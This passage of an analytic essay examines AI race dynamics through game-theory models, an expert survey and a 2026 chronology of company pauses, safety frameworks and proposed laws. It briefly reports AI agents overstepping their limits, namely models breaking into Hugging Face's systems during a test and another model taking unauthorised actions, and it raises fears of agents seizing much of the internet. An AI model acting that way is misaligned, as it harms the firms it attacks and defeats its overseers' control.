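Critch's stories leave out the possibility that competitors hold back for fear of a disaster that would ruin them all. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises as safety research progresses, but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

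Suppose two equal firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both go at full speed, and safety advances half as fast. If both slow to the pace of safety, they run no risk and their profits grow by 5 per cent a year. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so both are better off slowing down if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year. Each may still be tempted to get ahead of the other.

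Fudenberg and Koh found that the firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At risks in between, either pattern can last, as in an assurance game. Faster progress in safety and patience about future profits both make holding back easier to sustain. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a pause reduces it only if the leader pauses, and only until its rival catches up.

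They also found that firms are less likely to hold back if they can hide their progress for a time, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams were safest when they knew nothing about one another's capabilities, but the two models differ in timing. In the older model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can learn only how close its rivals are. In the newer one, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, which makes speeding up less attractive. AI companies release new models repeatedly and watch one another closely, so the newer result probably applies better to them.

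Gan's model has three AI companies and covers the period from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same level of research effort for all three, chosen in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent.

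The labs go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. Each wants to win the commercial prize for arriving first, and each considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates for all of them. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, averaging over two ways of separating the causes. If racing instead carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, that share falls to 44 per cent.

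When one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule. One lab's restraint still has some effect, so Waltz's no-effect claim is too strong for this model. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54 per cent, because each lab still gains as much by going faster.

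These figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but it is not independent evidence that the contest is that strong.

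### What experts expect from competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

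One of the 24 risks was competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at an average of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 if companies and governments carried on as they were. It tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

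The experts thought this chance would fall to 7 per cent if companies and governments made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. That is a larger proportional fall than for dangerous capabilities or for weapons and cyberattacks, which each fell from about 21 per cent to 12. The experts therefore seem to think policy can reduce competitive pressure. But the survey described these efforts in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The answers also do not separate what companies would do voluntarily from what governments would require.

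Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action is not enough, because a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost while society at large gets the benefits. This is their interpretation, though some of the experts also mentioned race pressures and the advantage of moving first. The percentages summarise beliefs about a situation with few precedents. Competition is also difficult to rate separately, because it does most of its harm by making other risks worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls it a risk amplifier for this reason, which is close to Waltz's idea of a permissive cause.

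### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The case against acting alone is strongest in a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, questioned whether AI developers are in one. She began with an ordinary arms race that is a prisoner's dilemma. Building costs 1, and a player that builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10.

She then assumed a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds. The table shows the average results, with Developer A's first.

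| | Developer B holds back | Developer B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Developer A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A does better to hold back if B holds back and to build if B builds, which makes this an assurance game as long as the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 90 per cent neither player should build even if the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the same reasoning to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

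Fudenberg and Koh also found three ranges of risk using a quite different model, which makes the general pattern more believable than either set of numbers. But Grace made up her payoffs, as she acknowledged, so we can't tell from the table which game real developers are playing.

One reply is that developers disagree about the danger. Suppose developer A thinks the chance of destruction is 60 per cent and developer B thinks it is 20 per cent. B expects to gain 5 by building alone, so B builds whatever A does. A knows this and builds too, because A expects to lose 7 on average by building and 10 by holding back. One confident developer is enough to start a race among rivals who would all have preferred to wait. Persuading that one developer could then change the result, as in Granovetter's model of protest.

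Grace reports another reply, from friends, that racing to decide who controls the future may still be worth it if the other side is going to build powerful AI anyway and there is even a small chance of surviving it. Grace answered that the loser's safety work may help the winner. She built a model in which half of one player's safety work also protects the other. In one case, the rival puts all its effort into capability. A player that chooses full safety gives up a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, but this is still its best choice because making the rival half safe is worth more than that chance.

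In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the precautions of developers that lose the race do nothing to make the outcome safer. Whether a careful developer can do any good while trailing its rivals therefore depends partly on whether they would use its safety research. Grace called her models flawed and claimed only that they make it unclear whether racing is wise.

Companies may also race even if it is unwise. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace grants that developers say they are racing and behave accordingly, but denies this shows that going fast is good for them. If she is right, better information might slow them down. It would not change what the depositors and shopkeepers in Waltz's examples do, because they already understand their situation.

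### Is the race partly a belief?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued in 2025 that the AI race between the United States and China is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. If each country thinks the other is racing, both speed up, which confirms the belief.

Some people also benefit from the belief in an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes technology companies promoting the idea in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the danger of Chinese dominance in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. Companies that spread the belief can discourage their own government from setting a rule that would bind them all.

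Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build AI far more capable than people. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach human-level AI first. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, disputes the idea of a single finish line and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in the technology.

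A structural theorist can reply that American companies would compete for customers and investment even if China had no AI industry. A race that begins with a false belief can still harm anyone who ignores it, as a bank run started by a false newspaper story can. People in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to take risks after their rival did, and a government cannot be sure what its rival intends. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

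They add that a state with a decisive lead in AI might end anarchy by putting itself above all the others. If governments believe this, falling behind looks as dangerous to them as being conquered. But if the winner loses control of its AI, the AI might end up in charge, and the winner would be no safer than the loser.

Grace drew a different conclusion from American fears of China. If the United States would regulate AI were it not afraid of China overtaking it, then China could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States to agree.

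## What has followed when AI developers acted first?

Grace considered what one government might propose to another. AI companies have also taken precautions before their rivals agreed to match them, and they did so often enough between 2023 and 2026 that outsiders could compare the promises with what followed.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has the most explicit theory of why acting first should work, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can publish safety techniques that others adopt, and that its example can put pressure on companies that would rather not follow it. His main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies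 almost always become more interested in the practice.

Amodei's theory is close to Waltz's account of how competition makes rivals alike. Other states copied the Prussian general staff because Prussia won wars. On Amodei's theory, other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions because Anthropic wins recruits and customers, even if those companies become no more conscientious. There is some evidence that customers respond too. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, a repost of Axios reporting, notes that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused demands from the Pentagon.

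Amodei acknowledges a drawback to the theory: a company at the front of the field does more to raise its rivals' standards, but being there also speeds the field up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this drawback outweighs the benefit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better precautions and one towards AI far more capable than people. If even the best precautions are inadequate, the second race does more harm than the first does good. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

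The best early evidence for the theory is the spread of safety frameworks. In a framework, a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will need if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and by 2025 the research organisation METR had counted twelve that had done so. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

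The order of events fits the race to the top, but others besides Anthropic also influenced the companies. METR, under an earlier name, had promoted the idea from the start, and the British government asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Some of them might have written frameworks even if Anthropic had not. Publishing a framework also requires little of a company until one of its models reaches a threshold, so the spread of frameworks is weak evidence that rivals would copy a more demanding measure.

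### What if a rival releases without safeguards?

Some AI companies planned in their frameworks for rivals that lacked comparable safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without such safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that it was not adding meaningfully to the danger of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote.

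One can defend such clauses by the logic of the weakest effort. Once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second company that withholds its own protects few people and loses business. But the clauses make each company's precautions depend on its least careful competitor. If several companies have them, one company's reckless release could lead all the others to loosen their safeguards, even if each would have preferred to keep them. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

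In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its original policy to stop training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time that it did not make sense to bind the company alone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that tests for dangerous abilities had given more ambiguous results than it expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could provide some of the strongest safeguards in the old policy.

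In the first of these reasons, a company applies Waltz's argument about lone reformers to itself. It claims both that its restraint would not change the outcome and that it would suffer for holding back.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with promises to publish safety plans and regular risk reports, and to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. According to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, this shifted the policy's emphasis from a hard stop to something more flexible. The newsletter compares the company to a pilot whose checklist forbids take-off but whose rival is already in the air, and nobody outside the cockpit can stop the flight, however sincere the pilot is.

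Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the companies for the situation that Anthropic described. In the report that Atlas Daily reposted, he said the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic can answer that it has supported some laws, including California's, and that keeping a promise on paper when it no longer expected to honor it would have misled people. Critics can reply that a commitment to pause has value only when pausing requires a sacrifice, and that Anthropic dropped its commitment as the time for that sacrifice approached.

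### The employees' statement and the summer pauses

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would continue if companies in democracies stopped. Lawfare quotes his advice at the time to combine voluntary steps by companies with government actions "that bind everyone", and to keep the government actions as narrow as possible.

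By June both Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing how the industry might slow down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop development. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* attributes this position to concern that AI might begin to improve itself faster than society could manage the consequences. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. In an essay the same month, Amodei wrote that the policies safety advocates had focused on until then, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, were not enough.

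In July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace the whole frontier. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signatories.

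The signatories chose themselves, and the belief that nobody can slow down alone is convenient for people who do not want to slow down. But they work inside the competition and some direct it, so their testimony is better evidence of the pressure than an outsider's guess. Many said they wanted the race to go more slowly if everyone slowed, as a player in an assurance game would. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Depositors in a bank run lack this kind of knowledge about one another. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

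Two companies slowed down that summer, but only after things had gone wrong. During an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

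Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' statement, which both companies had endorsed within hours. The incidents alone seem enough to explain the pauses, since a company whose models have just attacked another firm has reasons to stop and find out why. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed to slow down predictably and in a way outsiders could verify, rather than deciding case by case.

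### The September essay and its critics

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in the attack on Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had pursued targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

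He said he had not supported the pause that others proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so the extra time would have been wasted. He thought current models could teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, and he said a company could take the first alone. It was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so they could check whether a company was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

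Other companies responded quickly. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to adopt the proposal on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but wanted to work through the details. Altman's promise is the clearest case in the record of a company announcing the same step as a rival because the rival took it first. However, the promise concerned inspection, which does not slow anyone down. The newspaper also noted that competition authorities might not allow companies to coordinate their pace, because an agreement among rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel.

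David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology and was his AI "czar" until March 2026, thought the companies were asking for too much. If they feared superintelligence, he wrote, they could simply agree not to build it. He objected to an exemption from competition law and to a system of government approval, and thought product liability would discipline the companies well enough (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei replied in his second essay that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone would not ensure safety. Sacks was right that a company may slow down without permission, but he did not address what happens if one company declines to join the agreement, which is the difficulty Waltz's merchants had with Sunday trading.

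The political scientist Dave Karpf doubted that the companies should design the rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that each of his proposals favoured Anthropic, which already did what it wanted the government to require of others. He was especially critical of the evaluators. Banks tolerate on-site inspectors because the law compels them to, he argued, but an evaluator whom a company admits voluntarily, and who earns a fraction of what its staff earn, will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compared this to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company whose books it failed to challenge.

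This is a strong objection to voluntary inspection as a permanent arrangement, though Amodei also wanted governments to make inspection compulsory. A rule isn't bad just because it would benefit Anthropic. In 1994 Waitrose and its competitors' staff both stood to gain from a law that bound every supermarket.

The third step met resistance at once. Amodei's essay had also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chip-making equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the plan. Anyone who asks a rival to slow down while trying to keep it behind should expect this response, as Britain found in 1907.

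### Six weeks in November

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares first traded publicly, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, released a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the organisers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its decision in February to drop the commitment to pause. More than a thousand people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

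On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

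CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while testing continued. It had brought in evaluators from METR and two other organisations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than a hundred others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Whenever a model advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it to help improve later models.

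Some people doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on other work anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pretence after such a public statement. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing Anthropic's earlier schedule, which embedded evaluators could check.

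A third commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. Suppose that powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance is 70 per cent, and it falls to 60 if Anthropic withdraws. This assumes that the rivals would behave the same way without Anthropic. If they instead went more slowly, and their chance of success rose to 75 per cent, withdrawing would be the better choice. Anthropic and critics such as Mowshowitz disagree mainly about what the rivals' chance of success would be if Anthropic withdrew, which nobody has measured.

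ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, though investors might have been expected to sell if restraint puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. They may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or expected laws that would also bind its competitors. Nolan mentions another possible cause, unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One day's trading is weak evidence of what the company will lose if a rival overtakes it in the spring.

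### How much time did these steps buy?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The AI Futures Project instead estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's estimates for two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

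| Measure | What the estimate assumes | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | The wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks for the first milestone and 4 weeks for the second |
| 60 to 90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months for the first milestone and 3.5 to 5 months for the second |

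Amodei proposed requiring the longer wait by law. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the last row generous and thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The figures are the middle of wide ranges.

The six-week delay slows progress so little because Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas during it and use the results when pretraining begins. A waiting period, by contrast, holds back each new model, which would otherwise speed up work on its successor. In the estimates, this delays the first milestone by roughly the length of one waiting period and the second by up to two.

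Amodei and Lifland can therefore both be right. A six-week delay may use up much of a company's lead and still hardly change when the dangerous technology appears, as Waltz would have predicted. The effect also depends on how close the nearest rival is. If the leader would have reached a milestone in June but waits until September, and a rival reaches it in July, the wait delays the first arrival by only a month.

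Anthropic's actual promise is also weaker than the assumption in the second row, because it is an experiment that the company may end and it covers only models that advance the frontier. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a wait of the same length now holds back more progress than it would have then.

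Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail.

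### What the estimates leave out

The figures measure direct delay and exclude any effect that Anthropic's example may have on other companies or Congress. According to the race-to-the-top theory, most of the benefit comes from that effect, and even a small one could matter more than the direct delay. If the 60- to 90-day wait became law, it would postpone the first milestone by about 60 days. An action that raised the chance of such a law by five percentage points would therefore postpone the milestone by about three days on average, as much as the six-week delay does directly.

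It is hard to judge whether Anthropic's steps have raised that chance at all. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published in the autumn of 2026, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry, and Amodei presents this as progress on his first proposal. But the attack on Hugging Face, the employees' statement and a resignation at Anthropic over safety had all alarmed politicians in the same few months. The politicians may have been responding to those events rather than to Anthropic's example. Goldstein and Freeman faced the same difficulty when they studied the great powers.

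A company's voluntary slowdown may also lead lawmakers to conclude that laws are unnecessary, as Sacks did. Amodei tried to prevent this by announcing the delay and his proposals for legislation in the same essay. In the first days of December, it was too early to tell whether any rival would delay its own training in response.

### From promises to binding rules

By the end of 2026, the companies, their employees and most of their critics agreed that voluntary steps were not enough, but they disagreed about what the rules should be. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the bill would have required no licence for evaluators, allowed the government to block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, and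 overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Sacks, by contrast, argued that its threshold, based on the computing power used in training, would eventually cover small companies far from the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Amodei's proposals six weeks later were stronger. He wanted companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations to test it. Under his proposals, the government could block training as well as release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. The change suggests critics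 can shift a company's public position, at least on what it asks of lawmakers.

Amodei described two ways for a law to slow frontier AI development. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. He preferred blocking models because this rewards companies for making them safer. Lifland preferred limiting computing power. He pointed out that the science of assessing a model's risks is still poor, so officials deciding whether a particular model is safe enough will face disputed judgements.

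The Democrats won control of the House in the November midterm elections, and CyberScoop notes that their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. It was still a discussion draft, and none of the three had become law by 4 December. Such a law would be a structural change on the broad reading, because it would alter what every American developer gains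 by racing.

It would not bind developers elsewhere. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Unlike the members of the Montreal Protocol, the signatories also have no way to penalize those that stay out.

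After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.
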